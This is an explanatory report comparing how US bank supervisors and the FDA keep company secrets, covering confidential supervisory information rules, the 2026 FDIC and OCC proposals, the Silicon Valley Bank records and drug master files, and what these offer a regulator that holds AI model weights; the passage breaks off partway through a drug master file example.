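# How bank and drug regulators keep company secrets, and what their rules offer a regulator that holds AI model weights

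## What do bank and drug regulators hold, and what would it mean to hold model weights?

Bank supervisors and drug regulators inspect companies and collect information that the companies keep from the public. Laws restrict who else may see or use it. Lawmakers and researchers are now debating whether a regulator should have similar access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, including their weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Regulators already hold bank examination reports and details of drug manufacturing processes, for example, and might come to hold files of model weights.

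A bank examination report is an agency's confidential assessment of a bank. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits in the United States, publishes a sample report on an invented bank to show examiners how to present their findings. In this sample, *Bank of Anytown* (2024), examiners give an $80 million bank in a depressed fishing area an overall rating of 3, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and a 4 for asset quality. They find that the bank has set aside about $325,000 too little for bad loans, enough to turn its reported half-year profit into a loss. They also note that the internal auditor reports to the bank's president, and they describe gaps in the monitoring of its computers. The report includes details about named borrowers. For example, Amhill Tool & Die has lost both contracts and trained employees, and the man who guaranteed its loans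 has a net worth of $375,000.

A depositor who saw this report early could withdraw money ahead of everyone else. A competing bank could try to win over the customers, and a hacker would know where to attack first. Amhill's competitors would gain too, although Amhill has no say in the examination.

The second object is part of an application to sell a medicine. Mondaq's *Considerations for Protecting Trade Secrets in FDA Correspondence* explains that companies seeking approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must submit extensive information, which often includes trade secrets. A typical example is the manufacturing process, including the starting materials, the order of the steps, the temperatures and times, the purification, and the tests that each batch must pass. A rival with this description could skip much of the trial and error needed to develop the process. A patent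 would protect the process for a limited time but would also publish it, while secrecy can protect it indefinitely unless the details leak.

A file of model weights is a very long list of numbers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July 2026 bill on federal oversight of the most advanced models, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns input into output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model. A rival developer would get a finished model without paying to train it, and a criminal group or hostile government could try to remove its safeguards. The bill lists both unauthorized access to weights and loss of control of a model as "critical safety incidents." Leaked weights could hurt people who have never dealt with the developer, whereas a leaked bank examination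 report mostly hurts the bank and its customers.

### Why regulators see secrets, and what they promise in return

The public cannot inspect a bank's loans or a drug factory. According to its manual, *Basic Examination Concepts and Guidelines* (2025), the FDIC examines banks to maintain public confidence in the banking system and to protect the fund that pays depositors when a bank fails. For those purposes, according to the manual, examiners must have access to all of a bank's records and employees. Published accounts would not be enough. In the Anytown example, examiners found by reading loan files that the published figures were wrong.

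Peter Wills makes the same case for AI in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, which describes supervision as the power to gather non-public information combined with the power to use judgement in acting on it. A supervisor with both powers could learn of a new capability before the developer announced it, and could delay its release if the danger were serious.

Agencies could in principle collect all this and publish it. They usually don't, because companies are more candid when the regulator limits who else sees what they share. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, made this case in August 2026 when it proposed new disclosure rules. It argued that if criticism of a bank became widely known, customers and investors might leave and depositors might start a run (OCC, 2026). Banks would then be "apprehensive about openly sharing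 information", and examiners would find it harder to criticise them frankly.

This account comes from an agency that secrecy also protects from criticism, and nobody can count the admissions that bankers would have withheld under other rules. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of frontier AI, describes at least one historical counterexample. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread about them and published what it found. Presumably the banks thought a published finding would do less damage than the rumour. The OCC itself now thinks its rules give too much weight to secrecy, because they make it hard for a bank to share findings with a possible merger partner and keep the public from seeing how the agency works. Its proposal would let banks disclose supervisory information without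 prior approval in six situations, subject to safeguards.

The promise of confidentiality also serves different purposes in different industries. Bank examiners can already demand any record, so confidentiality helps them learn things they would not know to ask for, such as an early warning from a worried manager. A drug company has to describe its process or go without approval, so the promise mainly protects the company's investment in that process. The bargain is currently closest to a real exchange in AI, because developers can refuse. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, called for a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the protections attached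 to that access, including terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity and permitted use.

### The legal terms

A trade secret is generally information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Some agencies use a narrower definition. Under the FDA's *Public Information* rules (1977, as amended), a trade secret is a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device for making or processing goods. It must result from innovation or substantial effort and relate directly to production. A customer list could therefore be a trade secret under the general definition but not under the FDA's.

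Such a list could still be confidential commercial information, which the FDA defines as valuable business data of a kind that companies customarily hold in strict confidence. The FDA withholds both kinds of information from the public. Marking a document "confidential" does not put it in either category, because under the FDA's rules the mark does not oblige the agency to keep the document secret.

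The main US disclosure law is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request a federal agency's records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers private business information, Exemption 5 covers privileged government documents, and Exemption 8 covers bank supervision records. The examination report falls under Exemption 8. Bank supervisors call it confidential supervisory information (CSI), which has its own rules on who may share it.

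### Keeping a copy or looking in place

FOIA applies to records that an agency has, so it matters whether the regulator takes a copy. Under custody, the regulator keeps its own copy on systems it controls, as the FDA does. A company cannot withdraw records it has submitted, such as a formula, and the agency keeps them until its routine schedule allows it to dispose of them.

Under in-place review, the regulator examines information on the company's premises or systems and takes no copy. In July 2026, the three main federal bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC) moved towards this method for banks' most sensitive material, including network diagrams, detailed results of penetration tests (simulated attacks on a bank's computers) and plans for replacing senior managers. In their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026), they promised to consider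 on-site review, or direct digital review on the bank's own systems, "to minimize collection and storage". Bank managers identify what they consider highly sensitive, and examiners discuss it with them and choose the method. Examiners may still take the information afterwards if they decide the supervisory record needs it, and the statement gives banks no right they could enforce in court.

The financial industry complains that a company loses sight of its data when a regulator takes custody of it. SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), a paper from a trade association for securities firms, says that an institution can see little of how an outside system copies, redistributes, guards or disposes of what it has sent. In-place review avoids the extra copy, but the regulator then depends on equipment that the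 company runs. The regulator may also struggle to repeat a test a year later, or to prove a disputed finding, if the company has since changed or deleted the original.

A regulator could receive the model weights, or its staff could work with them at the developer's site. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) recommends secure research environments for auditors who need unrestricted access, because these environments allow flexible testing with less risk that someone leaks or reconstructs the model. It also describes remote interfaces through which auditors could run some tests of a model's internal workings without receiving its weights.

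### Seven threats to a secret

A safeguard that works against one threat may be useless against another. A court can still order a regulator to hand over encrypted files, and criminal penalties will not deter a hacker in a country that refuses to extradite. Any protection for information a regulator holds therefore has to be assessed against seven separate threats.

1. A public records request. Anyone may ask for the file, and the FDA normally has 20 working days to decide whether to release it. To refuse, it needs a legal prohibition, or an exemption together with harm that it can reasonably foresee.

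2. A lawsuit. Investors who sue a bank may want its examination report as evidence. Bank supervisors can invoke the bank examination privilege, which the law firm K&L Gates traces to the need to "preserve candor". The privilege is qualified, so a court may override it.

3. A rival. A competitor might obtain a secret through a leak. It could also benefit without seeing anything, if the regulator relied on one company's test data to approve another company's product.

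4. Another agency. A drug regulator's file may interest prosecutors, tax officials or the military. The FDA's rule on *Disclosure to other Federal government departments and agencies* (2015) allows it to share many exempt records under a written agreement that the recipient will not pass them on without permission.

5. A dishonest official. A federal criminal statute forbids bank examiners to disclose the results of an examination, but Banking Perspectives' *Are Banking Regulators Special?* points out that no federal statute explicitly binds people who are not examiners. Loose internal access makes abuse easier. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's internal watchdog, warned that some examiners might be able to open sensitive personal data without needing it for their work.

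6. A hacker. Wills lists this among the drawbacks of supervision, since an agency that holds many companies' secrets is an attractive target. It has already happened to the OCC. The ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026) connects the regulators' July statement with an intrusion at the OCC that exposed highly sensitive information.

7. The government's own change of mind or purpose. Exchanges between a bank and its supervisor normally stay private, yet the Federal Reserve published a review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank after the bank failed in 2023, as the Sun Journal reported. An agency may also keep a secret faithfully and put it to a use that the company never expected.

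A U.S. Senate bill on AI shows how a change of purpose might come about. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of the largest models to give the Secretary of Energy materials for a testing programme on request, and those materials may include model weights. The same programme would have to prepare options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization". A developer could therefore have to give its most valuable asset to an office that must also consider whether the state should take over its business. The bill has no clause on trade secrets or FOIA, so developers would have to rely on general law to protect their secrets. The bill had not become law by February 2026.

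### Showing the weights to a regulator instead of the public

Developers can already open a model to outside inspection by publishing its weights. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), outsiders can then look for flaws and evaluate the model in ways that a closed release does not permit, and they can check one another's results. These gains depend on enough people having the skill and coordination to act on what they find. However, *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) explains that a developer that has released a model openly has no technical means of preventing dangerous uses and no way to verify how people are using it.

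One proposal is to give regulators confidential access to a model's weights, which would allow some of the inspection that releasing the weights allows, without the release. Government staff, or auditors working for them, could then do more than send questions to the model and read its answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that an auditor with the weights can query the model, see all of its trained parameters, and always calculate from them the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that higher levels of assurance will probably require access this deep, or permission to modify the model as part of a test. It also warns that such access could expose the model to leaks, theft or sabotage.

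The first of the proposal's two weak points is that when only the regulator can see the evidence, outsiders have little chance of noticing that it has failed to act. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns about the bank for years. As *Who Can Say No?* recounts, it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend. If model weights were published, outsiders could at least run their own tests.

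The second is security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), drawing on earlier research, warns that protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years. If an agency also held a copy, both it and the developer would need that level of protection, because a thief could steal the weights from either one.

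## How do bank supervisors obtain a bank's secrets, and who controls them afterwards?

US banks must admit examiners as a condition of doing business, and three federal agencies share the job of examining them. Section 481 of title 12 of the US Code requires the OCC to appoint examiners for national banks. These examiners may investigate all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Section 1820 gives the FDIC a similar power over the banks whose deposits it insures, and the FDIC is the main federal supervisor of state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Reserve examines state-chartered banks that belong to the System (section 325) and bank holding companies (section 1844).

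Examiners can ask for a bank's records without suspecting it of wrongdoing. A prosecutor or private litigant usually needs a subpoena, a search warrant or court discovery, each tied to a particular case. The Supreme Court relied on this difference in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), which held that New York's attorney general could sue national banks to enforce state law but could not subpoena their records without going to court. The reason was that federal law largely reserves the power to inspect a national bank's books for the OCC.

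The agencies can issue subpoenas too, but they seldom need one for a routine examination. A bank that refused access would risk an enforcement order and a fine, and it would antagonize the examiners who rate it. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, says in *Modernizing supervision and regulation* (2026) that the rating affects how regulators treat the bank's applications and what it pays for deposit insurance and borrowing.

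Federal law requires a full on-site examination of most banks at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. Examiners spend a few weeks at a small bank, but at the largest banks resident examiners work all year, often from offices inside the bank, and can ask for a document as soon as they learn it exists.

Examiners start an examination by sending the bank a letter that describes what they want to look at. They end it with a report of their findings and the bank's ratings for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, known together as CAMELS. Some findings are "matters requiring attention", which the bank must fix. Others are observations that need no formal response, although Bowman values them as early signs of trouble.

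Several agencies may read the same report. When the Federal Reserve supervises a holding company, it must by law rely as far as possible on examinations by the subsidiary bank's main supervisor, so its staff need to see those reports and sometimes the supporting papers. Each extra reader adds a place the material could leak from. In July 2026 the agencies promised to limit the sending and storage of the most sensitive files (Sanneh 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*), which should reduce that risk.

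### What counts as CSI, and who owns it

Under the OCC's current rules, "non-public OCC information" covers almost everything that the agency creates or obtains in its work and may withhold from the public. The OCC's August 2026 proposal would keep that broad category and define CSI as the records within it that the agency may withhold under Exemption 8, or under Exemption 5 because of the bank examination privilege. CSI would include examination reports, letters to banks, internal memos and investigation files, but not confidential information about the OCC's own finances.

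Documents that a bank wrote itself are harder to classify. The OCC gives the example of a business plan stored on a bank's own computers. The plan is not CSI if it is in the bank's possession, was not prepared for a federal bank regulator or the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in response to their supervision or enforcement, and contains no feedback from those agencies. The bank may then show it to anyone. If an examiner asks for the plan and the bank sends a copy, the OCC's copy is CSI because the bank supplied it for supervision, but the original on the bank's computers remains unrestricted.

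If the bank added a page summarising what examiners thought of the plan, the new version would be CSI even on the bank's own computers. So would a plan that the bank wrote because examiners had told it to fix a problem. The restrictions therefore depend on why someone created a document, what it contains and who holds it, so two identical files can have different legal status.

A rule of this kind for AI would let a developer keep using and selling its model after giving the regulator a copy of the weights. The regulator's copy would be confidential, but the regulator's written assessment of the model would be CSI wherever it was held, including on the developer's servers. The developer would need permission to show the assessment to a customer or an investor.

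The OCC's present rules describe all non-public OCC information as the agency's property, so a bank holds its examination report but doesn't own it. Ownership gives the agency a reason to control the report after the bank receives it. Under the proposal, the OCC would own the information in its own possession, but its property right in a bank's copy would extend only as far as its power to forbid further disclosure. Conditions on disclosure would still apply when the information was passed on, and someone who obtained it without authority could not lawfully copy or share it. Only the OCC could waive the examination privilege, whatever the bank did with its copy.

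The legal basis for calling the reports property is weaker than the rules suggest. In *Statement of Margaret E. Tahyar*, Margaret Tahyar (2025) told a House subcommittee that the agencies rely on a general statute about government property and have stretched it. Tahyar is a partner at a law firm that represents banks but testified in a personal capacity. The OCC also has doubts about using that statute to threaten prosecution, and proposes to remove the reference from its rules.

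A bank cannot consent to the release of a supervisor's report about itself, partly because its consent would affect other banks. If banks with good ratings could publish them, depositors would suspect any bank that stayed silent of having a poor one, and confidentiality would soon stop protecting any bank. The OCC also worries that if a buyer could make a merger depend on the target's next rating, examiners might come under pressure to adjust their findings to suit the deal.

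Restrictions on sharing supervisory information burden banks that have ordinary reasons to share it. The FDIC's present rules, which *Disclosure of Information* (2026), its June 2026 proposal, would replace, are the strictest in this respect. A bank needs prior approval for almost any disclosure outside its own staff, except for certain examination materials that it may give to its parent company. A bank that wants to show a software supplier a criticism of the supplier's product has to write to the FDIC first. The agency concedes that it routinely approves many such requests and that the requirement appears to serve no significant purpose in those cases. The OCC already makes exceptions for a bank's lawyers and auditors, and for some consultants.

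### What the 2026 proposals would change

Both agencies would replace many individual approvals with standing permission, subject to conditions. The FDIC's list of recipients overlaps with the OCC's six situations but differs in several places.

| Who could receive CSI without prior approval | OCC proposal, August 2026 | FDIC proposal, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates (companies under common control with the bank) | Yes, with no confidentiality agreement | Yes, typically with no confidentiality agreement |
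| Service providers, including lawyers and auditors | Yes, if incorporated in the US or a US territory, with a contract, a business need and a confidentiality agreement; the bank keeps a log | Yes, with a confidentiality agreement; no US-only rule and no log |
| Candidates for senior executive posts | Yes, one at a time for each post, with board approval and a confidentiality agreement | Yes, after a job offer, with a confidentiality agreement |
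| Possible merger partners | Yes, up to three for a deal, with a confidentiality agreement and further conditions | Yes, if the partner is an insured bank; up to three in five years unless a written merger agreement exists |
| A merger partner's advisers | Yes, if they are US-based lawyers or consultants | Yes, for its lawyers and auditors |
| Non-profit bodies that combine data from many banks | Yes, with a confidentiality agreement and a written limit on what they collect | Not yet; the agency asks for views |
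| A shareholder with more than half the votes | Not yet; the agency is considering it | Yes, with a confidentiality agreement |

The FDIC's proposal would permit sharing with a person on the list only when it is necessary or appropriate for the bank's business. The OCC's general test is whether sharing is necessary or appropriate for effective supervision. That sounds narrower, but the agency accepts reasons such as assessing a merger or hiring an executive.

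Sharing CSI for a merger carries the most conditions. The two sides must already be negotiating in good faith. The possible partner may use the information only to investigate the deal, and must confirm in writing to the OCC that examiners did not write it for that purpose. It must also give up any legal claim against the OCC over errors or omissions in the material, and promise not to mention the CSI in any agreement with the bank. The last condition is meant to stop buyers from making a deal depend on a rating. The OCC admits that merging banks are already tempted to get around the present rules, because a buyer badly wants to know what examiners think of the bank it is buying.

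Both proposals rely mainly on the confidentiality agreement. It must be in writing and under US law, limit the recipient to using the information for the agreed purpose, forbid further disclosure, and restrict access to people who need the information for their work. It must also name the agency as a beneficiary with the right to enforce it. The agency needs this right because it is not a party to the agreement. Without it, the agency would have no claim under the agreement if a bank chose not to sue its own supplier over a breach.

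The OCC's version also requires the recipient to return or destroy the information when the relationship ends or the purpose is complete, and requires the parties to report violations to the OCC. A service provider would have to accept the OCC's regulation and enforcement as if the bank itself were doing the work. The FDIC only asks for comments on whether to require return or destruction of the information and submission to the FDIC's authority.

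If the OCC found that people were disclosing information for an improper purpose, it could order them to stop using it and to return or destroy it, separately from any contract. Compliance would be harder to check for an electronic report than for a paper one, because nobody can be sure that a supplier has deleted every electronic copy.

The log has a similar weakness. Banks would have to keep it only for service providers, and it would record general categories of information. It might show that a consultant had received "examination findings", but not which report or which employee opened it. Investigators tracing a leak would need much more detail. The OCC is asking whether each agreement should list everyone with access, and the FDIC is asking whether banks should keep any record of disclosures at all.

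The OCC wants US-only service providers because of data security, the difficulty of enforcing confidentiality contracts abroad, and the growing volume and importance of data in business. But a company incorporated in the United States can still store files or employ staff elsewhere. The OCC also exempts foreign affiliates from the restriction. It says it has not seen these problems with affiliates, and argues that a foreign parent needs the information to oversee its American bank.

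The two agencies disagree about parent companies. The FDIC would let a parent holding company share CSI with the same kinds of recipient as the bank could. The OCC decided against this for now because it does not supervise those companies and would find it harder to check whether they kept to the agreements. The OCC has the better argument, because a condition on sharing is worth little if the agency relying on it cannot check whether anyone follows it.

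Separate rules would apply to other government bodies. A bank supervised by the OCC could give CSI to the Federal Reserve or the FDIC for certain official duties if the OCC did not object within 15 days. The bank could answer another federal agency's demand for CSI if the agency had signed a confidentiality agreement and the OCC did not object within 30 days.

### Opening old records

Both agencies propose to relax secrecy after 25 years, but would give the decision to different people. The OCC would release a record at least that old in response to a FOIA request unless an exemption applied and there was also good cause to withhold it. It might, for example, black out personal details in a 30-year-old file. The OCC reasons that after so long most of the people involved have moved on, the criticisms in the record no longer describe the bank, and competitors can learn little from them.

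The FDIC would instead let banks disclose information about themselves that is at least 25 years old, provided that they complied with privacy and trade secret laws and the FDIC had not told them otherwise. A historian would then have to persuade the bank to release the information, but the bank might have merged or failed long ago, or might not want to publish old criticism. The OCC's version is more useful to people who want to study the supervisor, because it lets them ask the supervisor directly.

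Neither proposal would help anyone judge supervision while the people responsible are still in office. A 25-year rule adopted in 2026 would cover only records from 2001 and earlier, so it would exclude those from the 2008 financial crisis. The OCC has also asked whether it should publish ratings and major findings after some other period, possibly with the banks' names removed.

### Where the rules stand

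Both documents are proposals. The OCC set a comment deadline of 5 October 2026, and the FDIC extended its own from 31 August to the same day in *Disclosure of Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2026). Neither agency appears to have issued a final rule since then, so the older, stricter rules still bind the banks.

The Federal Reserve acted earlier, adopting a final rule in July 2020 that let institutions share CSI with all their affiliates and with service providers, according to Regulatory Report, a news service on financial regulation. In January 2026, Bowman announced that the agency was reviewing its approach again and might exempt certain uses from the definition of CSI. The Federal Reserve does not appear to have published a proposal yet.

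Even if the FDIC and OCC adopt their proposals, banks will face more than one set of rules. The proposals would bring the three agencies' rules closer together but leave material differences, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information*. State regulators also have their own confidential records. Their national association, CSBS, has asked the FDIC to make sure that banks do not release state material by mistake, since a state-chartered bank may hold files from both supervisors and confuse them. An AI developer that answered to several regulators would have the same difficulty unless those regulators agreed on a single set of rules.

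### Does secrecy protect banks or their supervisors?

Critics of the present system rarely ask the agencies to publish current examination reports. Tahyar accepts that recent reports on existing banks need protection when they contain competitive information or could threaten financial stability. Senator Bill Hagerty (2026), who wants the agencies to narrow their rules, also calls confidentiality a useful part of supervision. The disagreement is mostly about whether to release old records and statistics, and who besides the agencies may see the rest.

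Tahyar's main complaint is that outsiders cannot tell whether supervision works. Most researchers cannot see examination reports, even very old ones, and outsiders cannot repeat the few studies that use confidential data. Banks cannot tell a congressional committee about a supervisory action without risking being accused of a crime, so Congress oversees the agencies while knowing little about their daily work. Hagerty has asked the agencies to let banks share CSI with members of Congress in confidence, according to Dinsmore's *FDIC Moves to Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules*.

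This matters more than it once did because examiners now exercise more judgement. In the early twentieth century, according to Tahyar, they looked mostly at a bank's reserves and the length of its loans, which left less room for dispute. They now also assess the quality of management and internal controls. In the first half of 2024, two-thirds of large financial institutions had a less than satisfactory rating, while the Federal Reserve described the banking system as strong in capital and liquidity. The examiners may have found weaknesses that the financial figures did not show, or they may have judged managers too harshly, and outsiders would need to read the findings to know which.

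Appeals are not much of a check on supervisors. Between January 2007 and 2020, the FDIC carried out 111,516 examinations, and banks filed 50 appeals against its findings. In the 17 appeal decisions published in 2024, the banks' only success was one partial victory. Tahyar takes these numbers as a sign of weak checks and balances. They might also mean that examiners are usually right, or that banks settle their disagreements before the formal stage. Secrecy makes it hard to tell which explanation is correct.

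Some senior officials now agree with part of this criticism. Bowman warns that limits on sharing CSI can "shield abusive supervisory behaviors" and can stop banks from telling one another about new kinds of fraud. The OCC thinks its own rules put too much weight on confidentiality. All these critics either represent banks or want to reduce the burden of supervision, which may bias them. But someone who thought supervisors were too lenient could also make the argument about accountability.

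The main argument for secrecy is that disclosure could start a run on a bank and make bankers less frank. Tahyar answers that the fear of runs dates from before deposit insurance, and that secrecy has since spread well beyond its original purpose. This answer is only partly convincing, because federal insurance generally covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank. Businesses often keep far more than that in one account, so they have good reason to withdraw it early if the bank seems to be in trouble.

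### The Silicon Valley Bank records

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023. Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision, along with records that it normally keeps secret under its rules. The agency had to decide specifically to release them, because a bank's failure does not make its records public. According to Regulatory Report's *Fed set to release Silicon Valley Bank review findings Friday* (2023), Michael Barr, then the vice chair for supervision, justified the release on the grounds that the bank had already failed and that the way it failed had threatened the wider financial system.

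The Federal Reserve's *Silicon Valley Bank review supervisory materials* lists 25 documents. They include examination reports going back to 2017, letters about the bank's governance and liquidity, a briefing on rising interest rates from less than a month before the bank failed, and a draft agreement between the bank and its supervisors dated the day of the failure. Supervisors wrote most of this material. An AI regulator could likewise publish its warnings to a developer without publishing the developer's weights.

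The records embarrassed the agency as well as the bank. When SVB failed, it had 31 open warnings about its safety and soundness, three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough. Depositors, investors and most members of Congress could not have known about the warnings in time to act on them.

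SVB's failure doesn't clearly support either side of the argument about runs. The supervisors' warnings stayed secret until the bank failed, but secrecy did not save it. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in one day after SVB itself announced losses on its investments, and most of its deposits were above the insurance limit. The speed of that run suggests that publishing the 31 warnings a few months earlier might simply have brought the collapse forward, though it might also have forced the managers to act. The Federal Reserve released the records only after SVB had failed, when they could no longer start a run there.

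The effect on frankness is harder to judge. Bankers learned in April 2023 that the Federal Reserve might publish recent examination letters if their bank failed. If their frankness depended on an absolute promise of secrecy, they should have become less frank. Three years later, however, the banks' complaints to the OCC were that they could not share enough. This is weak evidence, since banks want to choose what to share and would be unlikely to admit that they had become less open with examiners. But it does suggest that they can accept a rare exception for a failed bank.

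The release supports Tahyar's complaint that only the regulator gets to choose what to disclose. The Federal Reserve decided which records to publish and used them in a review of its own conduct that it prepared in under seven weeks. A bank that thought its examiners had treated it unfairly could not have published such records itself. Tahyar also cites a 2017 case in which New York's financial regulator published its confidential ratings of the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ just as the bank was moving to OCC supervision. New York had the legal power to publish them in the public interest, but the timing had nothing to do with financial trouble at the bank.

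Even so, publication let outsiders argue about what went wrong. The 2023 review partly blamed weaker standards and less assertive supervision. Bowman, who now holds Barr's old post, blames examiners for spreading their attention over too many subjects and missing the interest-rate and liquidity risks that brought the bank down. Anyone can check both explanations against what the examiners wrote at the time, which is not possible for a bank that is still open.

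## How do drug regulators use a company's secrets without passing them to rivals?

Drug regulators constantly need one company's secrets to decide what a competitor may sell, whereas bank supervisors seldom face the equivalent problem. Most of the products that drug regulators approve are copies, and the case for each copy depends largely on tests that another company ran. *Working Together to Increase Access to Generic Drugs* (Kozak, 2026) reports that the FDA approved or tentatively approved 939 applications for these copies, known as generic drugs, in the 2025 fiscal year. Generics make up more than 90% of the medicines that Americans receive. The agency therefore needs rules about how it may use a secret as well as who may see it.

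### What companies hand over

The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section bars anyone from selling a new drug across state lines without an approved application. The application must include full reports of the studies of the drug's safety and effectiveness, a list of its components, its exact composition, and a full description of how and where the company makes it. The FDA can also ask for samples, and it may refuse an application that leaves out a study without explaining the omission.

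Secrecy protects the manufacturing description much more than the study reports. A rival has to read the description to benefit from it. Clinical trials (tests on people) are valuable mainly because they persuade the regulator, so a rival can benefit without reading the reports if the regulator relies on them to approve the rival's drug.

### What the FDA keeps secret, and for how long

Section 314.430 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) sets out what the FDA may reveal about a drug application at each stage. Before approval, the FDA may reveal almost nothing, and it will not even confirm that an application exists unless someone has already made that public. FindLaw (2025) reproduces a matching rule for the earlier application that a company files before testing a drug on people. An application's existence is a commercial secret because competitors could learn from it what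 the company is working on and roughly when it hopes to start selling. An AI regulator that announced it was testing an unreleased model would give away much the same information.

The FDA keeps the contents of a drug application confidential until approval, even if the application's existence is already public. Its commissioner may release a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data when the public needs it to consider a particular issue, such as one that outside advisers will discuss at an open meeting. Since 2025 the agency has also published complete response letters, including some about drugs it has not approved.

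As soon as the FDA approves a drug, anyone may see a summary of the safety and effectiveness data, reports of side effects with the patients' names removed, and the FDA's correspondence with the company, apart from any trade secrets in it. The full trial data usually stay closed for longer. They become available on request when the FDA approves the first generic version or could have approved one if anybody had applied, or when the company abandons its application or loses its final appeal against a refusal. In each case the company can still object that there are extraordinary circumstances.

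Drug regulators keep manufacturing methods, quality-control procedures and quantitative formulas secret no matter how old the drug is. They can release this information only if it is already public, or if the product has been abandoned and the information no longer counts as a trade secret or confidential commercial information. The drug rules have no equivalent of the bank agencies' proposals to open most records after 25 years. This makes sense because a 30-year-old process may still be the cheapest way to make the drug.

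Section 20.61 keeps trade secrets and confidential commercial information from the public and involves the company in defending them. According to the current text in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the FDA must try to notify the company when someone requests protected records and the agency thinks it may have to release them. The company then has 10 working days to object. If the FDA rejects the objection, it must wait another five working days before releasing the records, so the company has time to ask a court to block the release. If the FDA refuses a request under Exemption 4 and the requester sues, the agency requires the company to join the case and defend the secret, and a company that doesn't may lose the protection.

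A company can mark information as exempt from disclosure when submitting it, but the mark expires after 10 years. The FDA must still notify the company about older records if it has substantial reason to think they may be exempt, but a company with a valuable old process would be unwise to rely on an official to recognise that.

### When an answer gives the formula away

The FDA's rules can require a rival to match a formula that the agency must keep secret. A generic injection must generally contain the same inactive ingredients as the original, in the same concentrations, apart from preservatives, buffers and antioxidants. The original maker's exact quantities are confidential, but a generic company that has worked out a likely formula can ask the FDA whether it matches.

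Until February 2026 the FDA usually answered only yes or no, because trade-secret law prevented it from explaining. Alston & Bird's *Q1/Q2 Sameness* (2026) describes how companies that got a "no" had to work out the reason by reverse engineering the original product and going back to the agency repeatedly. A law signed on 3 February now requires the FDA to name the ingredient that differs and, if the quantity is wrong, to say by how much.

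Suppose the original injection contains 5 milligrams per millilitre of an ingredient that helps the drug dissolve, and a generic company proposes 4. Under the old practice, the FDA would have told the company only that something was wrong. Now it tells the company that the amount of this ingredient is off by 1 milligram per millilitre. The company can conclude that the right figure is 5 or 3, and if the FDA does not say which, one more enquiry will settle it. The company then knows a quantity that the FDA would refuse to give to a journalist.

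Congress allowed these answers without declaring the formulas public. The bill behind this change, the U.S. Senate's *Increasing Transparency in Generic Drug Applications Act* (2025), described the answers as disclosures authorized by law, so that officials who gave them would not break the Trade Secrets Act. As introduced, it left the legal status of all other formula information unchanged, and Alston & Bird report the same limit in the enacted law. The old system also revealed information about formulas, since every "no" ruled out one guess. The new law lets generic companies get this information faster and more cheaply, which disadvantages the original maker, and it probably spares the FDA some repetitive letters.

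### One supplier and two competing customers

A drug's maker often buys the active ingredient from a supplier that may not want its customers to know how the ingredient is made. A drug master file lets the supplier give that information directly to the regulator. The FDA's *Guideline for Drug Master Files* (1989) sets out the main steps. Generics Bulletin's *Updated DMF Guidance Reflects GDUFA II* describes a draft revision, the first in 30 years, that added electronic filing and the requirements of newer laws.

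A hypothetical chemical company, Larkfield, makes the active ingredient of a blood-pressure drug. It sells the ingredient to Aster and Brook, which make competing generic tablets. If Larkfield shared its production method with either customer, that customer could make the ingredient itself or take the method to a cheaper supplier.

1. Larkfield sends the FDA a master file that describes its materials, the steps of its process and its quality controls. No law requires it to do so. The FDA checks the file's format and content and gives it a number. Because the file will support generic applications, Larkfield also pays a fee and the FDA makes a further check for completeness. The agency then adds the file to a public list, which the FDA's *Types of Drug Master Files (DMFs)* page provides. The list shows that the file exists but not what is in it.

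2. Larkfield writes a letter of authorization for Aster and a separate one for Brook. Each letter names the customer and identifies the file and the product or process that it covers. Larkfield sends the letter to the FDA and a copy to the customer, who includes it in its application.

3. Aster applies for approval of its tablets, and the FDA now reviews the technical contents of Larkfield's file. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *FDA Releases Final Guidance on the Review of Drug Master Files* explains that the review can sometimes start six months before a generic application arrives. Even then, Larkfield must provide a letter that gives the future application's number.

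4. The reviewers find that the file does not show how Larkfield removes a toxic by-product. They send the details to Larkfield alone. They tell Aster the general subject of the problem and that the file needs more information. Larkfield sends the missing data to the FDA and a copy of the covering letter to Aster, which then knows that its supplier has replied.

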